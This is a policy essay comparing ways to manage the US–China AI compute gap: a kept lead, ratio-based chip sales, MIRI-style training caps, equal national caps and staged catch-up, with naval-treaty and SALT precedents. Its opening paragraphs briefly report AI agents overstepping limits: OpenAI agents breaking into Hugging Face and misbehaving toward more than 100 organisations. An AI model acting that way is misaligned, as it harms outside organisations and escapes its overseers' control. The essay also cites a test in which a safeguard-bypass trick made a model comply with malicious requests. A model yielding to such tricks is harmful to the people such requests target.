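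This argument has some merit, but the summer's incidents count against it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, an American company, while the US was ahead. American companies also race one another, and a longer lead over China would not relieve that pressure. Amodei's second step is meant to deal with it, which suggests he does not expect the lead to be enough by itself.

Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take less care. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test measured how easily people could misuse the models, so it shows little about whether Chinese developers would lose control of one.

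Anthropic also thinks the prospects for productive talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, and it calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The reasoning seems to be that a government that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from limits, and that a government well ahead can offer them with less risk. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the same controls hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

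### Parrack's case for giving up some of the lead in models

Parrack, the Forethought researcher, would let American companies give up more of their lead in models. He thinks the lead in models is worth only a few months and is easily stolen, while the lead in compute would take years to close. His proposed cap on research compute would leave companies free to deploy AI as widely as they like.

Parrack doubts that the US would lose much by slowing down. Haste has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and he notes that the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace could avoid some of these losses. It would also give American companies time to secure their models against foreign governments, which he says they are not on track to do. Both points are plausible,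 but the evidence for the first comes mainly from one company's problems in a single year.

Parrack's main argument is that the United States would keep an advantage even if China caught up in models. An AI worker is a running copy of a model doing a job. If the two countries have equally good models and equally efficient chips, and use the same share of their compute to run AI workers, the number of workers depends only on total compute. The United States could then run about nine for every Chinese one. Parrack calls nine something of a floor, because the ratio rises if both countries put the same amount of compute, rather than the same share, into research. In a conflict, he writes, the United States could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. He adds that more compute speeds up research, which would help American companies regain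 lost ground.

A numerical advantage may matter less than this suggests. Several defenders for each attacker might not be enough to protect a computer network, because they have to cover every weak point and an attacker needs only one. Most American chips also serve paying customers, and the government would have to take over some of those chips in a crisis. Parrack considers three ways his argument might fail: China could pool its companies' chips while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls could collapse, or the United States could misjudge the race and fall behind. The collapse of export controls is the most serious of these, because every part of his case assumes that the 9 to 1 ratio will last.

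### A fixed ratio through chip sales

AI Frontiers has proposed managing that ratio directly by controlling both the quality and the number of chips sold to China, on the assumption that the Trump administration will sell them. The proposal would not slow AI research, but it is also meant to keep the American advantage fixed.

The AI Frontiers proposal would let Nvidia sell China only chips that are no better than the best ones China already makes in commercial quantities. American companies could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from each advance in American design. Nvidia's H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip. A one-off prototype would not count as commercial production, so a Chinese company could not gain access to better American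 chips by building one.

To decide how much compute American companies could sell to China, Washington would choose a target ratio of American to Chinese compute a little below the present one, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. If the United States has *U* units of compute, China has *D* units from all other sources and the target ratio is *r*, American companies could sell China up to *U*/*r* − *D* units. With the United States at 10 units and China at 1, a target of 8 to 1 allows China 1.25 units in total, so Washington would permit sales of 0.25 units, which would increase China's stock by a quarter.

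Under the formula, each unit that Chinese factories add to *D* reduces permitted imports by one unit, so China's total does not change. China would gain from its own chipmaking only once its factories supplied more than the whole allowance, and by then Washington would have no sales left to withhold. John Moolenaar's 10 to 1 rule for chip exports is a stricter version of the same idea.

Washington would also have to measure Chinese compute far better than it does now, when even Huawei's output is disputed. AI Frontiers warns that a yearly official estimate would magnify any mistake, because officials would use it to approve or block a whole year of orders and the chips would stay in use for years. China might also decline to buy the chips. In *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the earlier decision to sell China the H20, the research firm Rhodium Group judged that keeping China dependent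 on American technology did not fit with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

### How these plans look from Beijing

Each of these plans supports China's charge that the US wants to contain it. Amodei and Anthropic say openly that they want China to stay behind. Parrack would let China come close in models, where it is nearly level already, but keep the American advantage in numbers, which China cannot match soon. AI Frontiers would make China's position a number that American officials could adjust.

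Amodei's first two steps, Parrack's cap on research and the fixed ratio are milder than a freeze in one respect, because they all leave China free to build as many chips as it can. None of them requires Beijing to sign anything, so China's objection to permanent inferiority becomes an obstacle only if Washington wants an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) predicts that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and concludes that Washington must also be ready to use threats. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also considers Beijing far less likely to accept limits on its own AI development than it was to agree that humans should control nuclear weapons.

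Cold War history may add to the suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear coordination over more than a decade. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark proves little about policy, but it shows how an American success story can sound to someone on the other side.

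Anthropic's first reply is that it wants a "near-term lead" and means no harm to the Chinese people. In its favourable scenario, China still gets, by 2029 or 2030, capabilities like those of the American models of 2028. The rest of the scenario weakens this reassurance, because the lead keeps growing and strengthens the American coalition, which then extends the lead. A Chinese official who read that far would have good reason to call China's inferiority permanent.

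The second reply is that the inferiority is justified by how the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead. Repression has always needed large numbers of people willing to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove that need. It points to Xinjiang, where the security services already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale. It also says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, the Party would have been first to use it against American infrastructure.

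The evidence of repression is strong, and it is reason enough not to want the Party to dominate AI. But Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate" democracies needs more support than he gives it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a better model turns into military supremacy when someone still has to find the minerals, build the drones and train the units. Amodei expects AI systems to be hard to control, yet, as Bauschard notes, he assumes they will reliably serve whichever government owns them. An argument about the dangers of Communist Party rule also cannot persuade the Party itself, only Americans and their allies, that a deal Beijing dislikes is still worth seeking.

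A third reply is that Beijing may change its mind. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that China's position could shift as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written with Matt Sheehan, finds scepticism in China's technology and policy circles where officials have pushed back. This is the most hopeful reply, but it requires Beijing to fear AI more than it fears falling behind.

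A large lead also carries a danger. Bauschard warns that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while they still could. Anthropic, by contrast, expects overwhelming superiority to deter aggression. Who is right depends on whether Beijing thinks it can accept the result, and the same question arose in the best-known attempt to fix an unequal ratio by treaty.

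### The Washington Naval Treaty

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to stop a race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, some of them still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain received 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy received 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

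Hughes based the ratio on the strength of the existing fleets, so the treaty resembled a freeze. As with chips today, measured strength depended on what was counted. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done on them. Japanese experts disputed this method and calculated a higher share for Japan.

Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. If Japan got 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times. The difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew Tokyo would settle for 60%.

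In return for Japan accepting the 60% limit, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Without strong bases in the western Pacific, neither navy could easily fight near Japan, which made the limit less of a disadvantage than it looked. Japan accepted a similar restriction on its outlying islands. It also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, though the Americans and British kept or built extra ships to balance it. The treaty also saved Japan a great deal of money, because the navy was taking about a third of the government's budget in 1921.

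The settlement divided the Japanese navy. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% because he thought Japan could not afford a race with the United States and should avoid a war with it. Katō Kanji, his chief naval adviser and no relation, considered anything below 70% dangerous and humiliating. The minister won the argument but died in 1923, and the adviser later became head of the naval staff.

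The Washington treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, so the naval powers began competing to build those instead. The quarrel resumed in 1930 at a conference in London, where the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to smaller ships and prolonged the ban on new battleships until the end of 1936.

**Tonnage limits under the naval treaties**

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
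|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four types of ship that the London treaty added, Japan was allowed 69.75% of the American total. The United States also agreed to delay some of its heavy cruisers so Japan would stay near 70% in that class for the life of the treaty. Japan got almost exactly what it had asked for in 1921, but the treaty still caused a crisis. Katō Kanji and his allies claimed that the government had overridden the navy on a matter of national defence. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi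 Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year. A later navy minister forced out leading officers who had supported the treaties. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, and when they refused, it gave notice on 29 December that it would leave the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed two years later.

It is easy to argue from these events that inequality destroyed the treaty. Opponents had a grievance that any newspaper reader could understand, and better terms did not satisfy them because by then they objected to the lower rank itself. Beijing's objection to a freeze is also partly about rank, so a slightly more generous ratio might not remove it.

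But the battleship ratio was the same in 1924 as in 1934, and Japan kept to it for most of that time. Japan itself changed as the Depression ruined much of its countryside, the army seized Manchuria in 1931, and young naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932. The treaty's opponents rallied against the unequal ratio, but they won control of policy only because of these upheavals.

The years of restraint were also valuable. Neither Japan nor the United States began a new battleship between 1922 and 1937, and Japanese naval spending fell by about half in the first few years. When the limits ended, Japan suffered most because it was the weaker country. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated in 1941 that their fleet would fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944, and this forecast became an argument for attacking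 at once. Katō Tomosaburō had been right that Japan would do worse without a treaty. The closing window that Bauschard fears for China appeared for Japan after the limits had ended.

On balance, the Washington Naval Treaty is better evidence that an unequal limit can work for a time than that it must fail, but it offers much less support for a ratio of 9 to 1. If the United States had 9 units of compute, the treaty's 5 to 3 ratio would allow China 5.4, over five times the 1 unit it has now. Japan could accept 60% of the American tonnage because distance and the limits on bases made up for part of the difference, but geography gives no similar protection to a country that is short of chips. Hughes also began by offering to scrap ships that the United States was building, whereas none of the American plans to keep the lead would have the United States give up any chips.

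An agreement can be useful without lasting forever. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the naval limits lasted nearly fifteen years, so a compute treaty could achieve most of what he wants even if resentment eventually ended it. Getting China to sign would be the harder problem, since Japan entered the naval talks with a fleet already more than half the size of the American one and wanted to end an expensive race.

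## Equal limits for both countries

A treaty could avoid an unequal ratio by setting the same limit for the United States and China. Most published plans of this kind cap the compute used in each training run. Few spell out a much stricter option, an equal national cap on total compute. A low per-run cap would remove most of the American lead in new models but would not change the gap in chips. An equal national cap would close that gap, but only if the United States switched off chips or stopped adding them while China built more.

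### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades.

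Under the draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could train existing models with at most 10²³ additional FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The inspectors would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

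These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, took about three times as much computation as the cap allows, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the cap in under three hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computation. The draft also restricts research into such methods.

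The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but a council of 15, which decides most questions by majority. China would have one of five permanent seats, alongside the United States, Britain, France and Russia. The two-member council comes much closer to the equal seat that Beijing wants.

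### Who keeps the chips

Owners would keep their existing chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

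Factories could also keep making chips, provided inspectors tracked each one from production to installation. The draft sets no ceiling on any country's chip stock. The United States could therefore keep its nine units of compute to China's one, and even extend the lead, as long as it used the new chips for permitted work.

The council could limit yearly production to replacing old chips and "modest expansion". Depending on how it divided the new chips, that could come close to a freeze. But the Chinese government could block the limit or demand something in return for agreeing.

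The trade rules are mixed for China. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, but the draft doesn't require Washington to drop its own export controls, so China's chip shortage might continue. The whole council would have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could veto sales of machines that Chinese chipmakers badly need. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for equipment by pointing out that chips last only a few years, while a country with new factories could build up its supply and then leave the agreement.

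The draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. The same rule would apply to everyone, but Chinese chipmakers are behind Taiwan's. The text refers to "advancements", which could mean any improvement on a company's own methods or only an improvement on the best in the world. If it means any improvement, Chinese chipmakers could not legally catch up. Beijing would probably fight this provision hard, because it would restrict the chip supply that Washington controls least.

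### What China gains from the draft

China's main gain is that American companies would stop training frontier models. Scher and colleagues say that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Chinese inspectors would also work inside American data centres, and the technical body would share what it learned about declared training runs with both governments. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. American developers probably have more secrets worth learning, so any leaks would tend to narrow their lead further.

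*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. The Chinese government threatens war unless development slows, and the two governments reach an agreement. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, so the monitoring falls mostly on American sites. China sacrifices little by agreeing because it is short of chips and has less frontier training to give up. The scenario shows that identical rules could require the leading country to give up more, though it is not evidence that Beijing would bargain this way.

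The terms for leaving have a similar effect. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, and then hand over or disable its large clusters. With nine times as many chips, the United States would lose nine times as much. It might refuse, and Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers are hard to enforce.

### How other plans set the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, four of which name a training limit. The table also includes a 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil.

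**Limits on training one model, in FLOP**

| Plan | Ban above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10²⁵ | none listed |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny if a developer crossed it. Koopmanschap and Barten list this ceiling as a strict ban, even though Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.

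Extra chips help less in training when the cap is lower, and the highest bans set the limit at a thousand times the compute of the lowest. A site as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours at half its rated speed, but would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁷. American companies have more sites of that size, so under the higher limit they could reach the cap sooner and make more attempts at a good model.

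A low cap is also harder to verify. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days but would need about 32 years to break the 10²⁷ limit. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though they base this on a single study and assume no deliberate concealment. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. So the caps that would do most to equalise new models would also require the most intrusive inspections or the most trust.

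*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. By Scher and colleagues' measure, those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Both countries already have millions of H100-equivalents, so these limits make sense only for single systems or sites.

### What a low per-run cap leaves unequal

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, most of the American lead in new models would disappear because both countries could easily reach the limit. A Chinese company with 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a per cent of what ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese developers, could finish the largest permitted run in a little over a day. An American company with nine times as many chips would finish in about three hours but could not train its model any further. Better data or unpublished methods could still give the American company an edge, though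 the list of approved techniques would limit that too.

The MIRI draft would, however, let owners keep running models that have already been trained. The best of these are American and almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no Chinese company could legally train an equal under the low cap. As under a freeze on models, China would have to rely on the models it had when the agreement began, and its lag of some months would last as long as the agreement, which has no expiry date.

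The treaty by Miotti and Wasil avoids this problem but requires a large sacrifice. Its main provision limits the compute used in each training run, not the world's chips, although they call it a "global compute cap". It would ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. American and Chinese companies would both have to withdraw their best models, which would end the American lead in finished models.

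That was a modest demand in 2023, when few models were that large, but today it would remove most of the leading AI systems in common use. No one could recall the models that developers have already released for download. The treaty could take effect once two countries had ratified it, so the United States and China could begin without waiting for other countries.

Neither treaty would reduce the difference in total compute, so the United States could still run about nine copies of a model for every one China runs. If Parrack is right that this advantage would outlast a lead in models, a low per-run cap is a good deal for the United States, because it would be giving up a lead in models that it is likely to lose anyway.

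The number of copies matters more if AI can do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they focused on training. A year later, Amodei described models that increasingly help build their successors. An agreement made now might have to restrict what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues expect that this would require more invasive controls. If those controls failed, the United States could run about nine times as many AI researchers as China could.

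### Choosing the level of an equal national cap

Only a limit on total compute would close the gap in chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues come fairly close to proposing one. Under an international agreement, countries or groups of countries would divide production quotas among their chipmakers. The paper's examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, which also makes AI chips. Separate export rules would limit how many chips each buyer could have. A Chinese official would probably see little difference between this system and the present export controls.

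An equal national cap would instead give the United States and China the same ceiling, *c*. If the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, a ceiling between those numbers would require the United States to leave (9 − *c*)/9 of its stock unused and would let China grow its stock to *c* times its current size.

**Equal ceilings when the United States starts with 9 units and China with 1**

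| Ceiling for each country | US stock idled | Chinese growth allowed | Total in use at the start | Total if China reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | ninefold | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 44% | fivefold | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 67% | threefold | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 89% | none | 2 | 2 |

A ceiling of 9 lets the United States keep all its existing chips, but it permits a large Chinese build-up. The combined total could rise by 80%, even though the agreement is meant to slow AI down. Americans would object that their companies had stopped growing while China caught up. People worried about losing control of AI would object that two countries would soon have as much compute as the leader has today.

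A ceiling of 1 would slow development much more, because it would immediately cut the compute in use by 80%. The United States would make the entire cut, idling 89% of its stock, while China would only have to stop adding to its own. If China's present stock set the ceiling, both governments would also have a reason to overstate it, because a higher figure would let the United States keep more chips and let China build more. Existing estimates of that stock vary widely, so inspectors would have to make their own count.

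A ceiling of 5 keeps the eventual total at 10 but divides it evenly. The United States would still have to idle 44% of its stock, and the total would fall to 6 until China could make or buy four more units. A ceiling of 3 would change both countries' stocks by the same factor, cutting the American stock to a third and tripling the Chinese stock. The American companies that had to switch off two thirds of their chips would not see this as fair, even if it might look fair mathematically.

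The bill would be large in any case. If the United States has 72% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, a ceiling of 5 would idle about 6.4 million. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, those would have cost $200 billion. Newer chips provide the same performance for less, so the true figure is lower, but it would still be many billions. Most of the chips belong to private companies, which would expect compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the American government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it.

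Idle American chips would also worry the Chinese government, because a company could switch them back on in days, while China might need years to build as many. A breakout, meaning a quick escape from the agreement's limits, would therefore be much easier for the US than for China. This would give China good reason to ask the US to destroy the chips, as Hughes offered to scrap ships in 1921. The MIRI draft includes a procedure for certifying the destruction of chips, and its commentary suggests moving important hardware to other countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner's government left the agreement. The risk would also shrink with time, because unused chips become obsolete within a few years.

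Even destruction would not make the two countries equal in a breakout. American companies design the best AI chips and have long-standing arrangements with the Taiwanese factories that make them. If the treaty collapsed with both countries at 5 units, the United States could probably rebuild its lead faster. That may reassure Americans who think an equal cap gives away too much, but it also gives Beijing a reason to keep developing Chinese chips.

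### Allied compute, foreign data centres and other yardsticks

An equal ceiling for the United States and China doesn't cover compute in the rest of the world. By Epoch AI's count of where chips end up, about 18% of AI compute is in neither country. If the American stock is 9 units, the compute elsewhere is a little over 2 units, much of it in countries friendly to the United States. If both countries were held to 5 units, the United States and its friends might have 7 between them.

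American companies could widen that margin by moving chips they would otherwise have to idle. If the cap counted chips by location, a company could ship them to a data centre in Japan or Britain and keep using them from California.

Counting by owner would close that loophole but could hurt China, whose developers rent much of their compute abroad. An American cloud company that rented chips to a Chinese customer would use up part of the American allowance, so it might well drop that customer and keep the chips for an American one.

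Counting by user would be fairest, since each country's limit would apply to the compute its people control. It would also be the hardest to verify, because cloud companies would have to reveal who their customers are, and one company can rent compute in another's name.

The negotiators could also set one ceiling for the United States and its allies together, and another for China and its partners. That would suit China, but Japan or France would have to share a ceiling with the United States, and either might refuse to join.

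Equal totals are not the only version of equality, either. The two governments could divide 10 units by population or by economic output:

- By population, with about four Chinese for every American, the United States would get 2 units and China 8. The United States would idle 78% of its stock.
- By economic output at market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times as large, so the split would be roughly 6 to 4. The United States would idle a third of its stock.
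- By output adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is the larger one and the split would be about 4 to 6. The United States would idle more than half.

Each government would prefer the formula that gave it more. Allocating by population has moral appeal, but many in Washington would not take it seriously. Economic output at market exchange rates is perhaps the most promising compromise because it gives a ratio close to the 5 to 3 that Japan accepted in 1922. It would not give China equality, but it would allow China four times its present stock, and each country's share could change with its economy. Chinese leaders might find such a formula easier to defend at home than a ratio based on how many chips each country had on the day of signing.

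### Missile numbers in 1972 and 1974

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument about missiles, but the Americans had fewer. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It held each country's launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, at roughly the number already built or under construction. The United States had 1,710 and the Soviet Union about 2,350. The agreement was to last five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent treaty.

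Nixon could accept 73% of the Soviet number because the agreement left out most of the American advantages. It did not limit long-range bombers, and the United States had about three times as many as the Soviet Union. Many American missiles also carried several warheads, each with its own target, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a system. In total, the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

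Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, argued that the United States should never again accept lower limits than the Soviet Union. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment to that effect, and American negotiators had to seek equal numbers from then on.

The vote makes it less likely that Beijing's objection to a freeze is peculiarly Chinese. American senators refused to let future treaties set a lower limit for the US, even though the country was ahead in warheads and the agreement would expire after five years. A Chinese government would find it much harder to defend accepting a ninth of the American compute with no advantage elsewhere to make up for it.

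Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry missiles with multiple warheads. Within those totals, each could largely choose its own mix. An equal limit was easy to set because both countries already had between about 2,200 and 2,500 launchers and bombers, so neither had to give up much. If the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, no equal cap is close to what both countries have.

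Equal numbers did not end the dispute over quality. American missiles were more accurate, but Soviet missiles were generally larger and could carry more or bigger warheads, so Jackson complained that equal totals still favoured Moscow. The Vladivostok agreement also had not settled whether a new Soviet bomber had enough range to count or how to treat American cruise missiles. Negotiators argued about both for years and did not finish the SALT II treaty until June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never voted on it, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986.

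A cap on compute would raise the same kind of problem. A limit on the number of chips would resemble a limit on launchers, because one modern chip can do the work of many old ones. H100-equivalents are a better unit, but they leave out memory and software, in which American companies are strong. American chips might therefore get more work done even if both countries had the same number of H100-equivalents. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for a higher ceiling to compensate, and American negotiators would then face the complaint Jackson made.

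Throughout the talks, the two sides disagreed over whether to count forces in allied countries. The Soviet Union wanted the totals to include British and French missiles and the American aircraft based in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory. In 1972 it claimed the right to add submarines if America's allies built more of theirs, which the United States rejected. Brezhnev dropped these demands at Vladivostok, but the Soviet Union raised British and French missiles again in the 1980s. China would have a similar but stronger complaint about compute in Britain, Japan or the Gulf states, because American companies own some of the data centres there outright.

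The closest precedent for one country making most of the cuts is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the larger cut, and left British and French missiles out of the count, partly because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He also kept thousands of longer-range weapons. An American president who idled 44% of the country's compute would give up a much larger share of its strength in AI than Gorbachev gave up of Soviet nuclear strength, and would need to believe that this removed a danger at least as serious.

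## Letting China catch up before the limits bind

Under a staged allowance, the United States would stop adding compute while China kept growing for an agreed time, and then a common limit would apply to both. The United States would not have to switch off any chips. China would still be the weaker country when it signed, but it would have a schedule for catching up. However, each government would have to rely on the other to keep to the agreement several years later, when the other may have good reasons not to.

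### How long catching up takes

If an agreement holds the United States at 9 units of compute, while China starts with 1 unit and increases its compute at a yearly rate *g*, China has (1 + *g*)ⁿ units after *n* years. It catches up when it reaches 9 units, which takes ln 9 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

**China's progress from 1 unit while the United States stays at 9**

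| Yearly growth of China's stock | Years to reach 9 units | China's stock after three years | US to China after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 100% (doubling) | 3.2 | 8 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 200% (tripling) | 2.0 | 27, if nothing stops it | 1 to 3 |

Companies that can buy the best chips have achieved the faster growth rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, China would need 2.2 years to catch up. But China's compute stock has been growing more slowly than the world's, and it probably could not triple every year without many more chips from abroad.

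How long China needs to catch up depends more on its growth rate than on the exact size of the gap. If China doubled its stock every year, it would close a gap of 6 to 1 in 2.6 years and one of 13 to 1 in 3.7 years. The dispute over which chips to count as China's therefore changes the schedule by about a year.

The United States would also stay well ahead for most of the catch-up period. Over the whole period, China would have about 40% as much computing time as the United States. This share is the same at every steady growth rate, because slower growth increases both countries' totals by the same proportion. American negotiators could present the catch-up period as several more years of US leadership.

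All this depends on American compute not growing. If it grew by 50% a year while China's doubled, parity would take 7.6 years, and each country would end up with about 200 units, so AI development would hardly slow down.

### Home-made or American chips

One unit is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so China would need nearly 13 million more. Chinese manufacturers have so far supplied only about 904,000, by ChinaTalk's count.

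Suppose Chinese factories made half a unit a year, almost as much as that whole existing stock, and chips lasted five years. China's total would level off at 2.5 units, because each year's output would then only replace the chips wearing out. To keep 9 units running, the factories would have to make 1.8 units, or 2.9 million H100-equivalents, every year. If China relied on its own factories, it could therefore have a legal right to parity but never reach it.

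The US government could also slow those factories down. IFP has argued for banning all exports to China of the immersion lithography machines that print the circuits of advanced AI chips, and for more strictly enforcing the controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory those chips need. If the government did both while the allowance was running, it would break no promise about how many chips China may own, but China could hardly use its allowance.

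American chip sales could help China catch up much faster. IFP estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200, it would acquire 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. If American companies added 9 units in a year, China would add 0.2 to 0.4 units without American chips and 1.3 to 7.5 with them. At those growth rates, and with the United States held at 9 units afterwards, China would catch up in 6 to 13 years without American chips and in about 1 to 2.6 years with them.

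Under a staged allowance, American companies would need only 1.8 units a year to replace old chips, so the factories that had supplied their growth could supply China's. IFP reports that chip factories and memory suppliers were badly oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering double the normal price, so chips made for China almost certainly came at the expense of American buyers. That is a good argument against exports while both countries are building, but a much weaker one under a staged allowance.

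### A limit that binds on a date or at a level

The common limit could begin on a fixed date, with each country capped at the stock it holds that day. If China's compute grew 25% a year for three years before then, China would be stuck at a 4.6 to 1 disadvantage, and the agreement would only have delayed an unequal freeze. If China's compute tripled each year instead, the United States would be stuck with a third of China's compute. A fixed date would also encourage China to hoard chips before the deadline and American officials to hold up deliveries.

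The limit could instead begin when China reaches a set level, such as 9 units, however long that takes. That would remove the rush, but American companies would not know how long they had to wait. If the agreement let both countries resume growing after parity, China could stop at 8.9 units and keep the United States waiting indefinitely.

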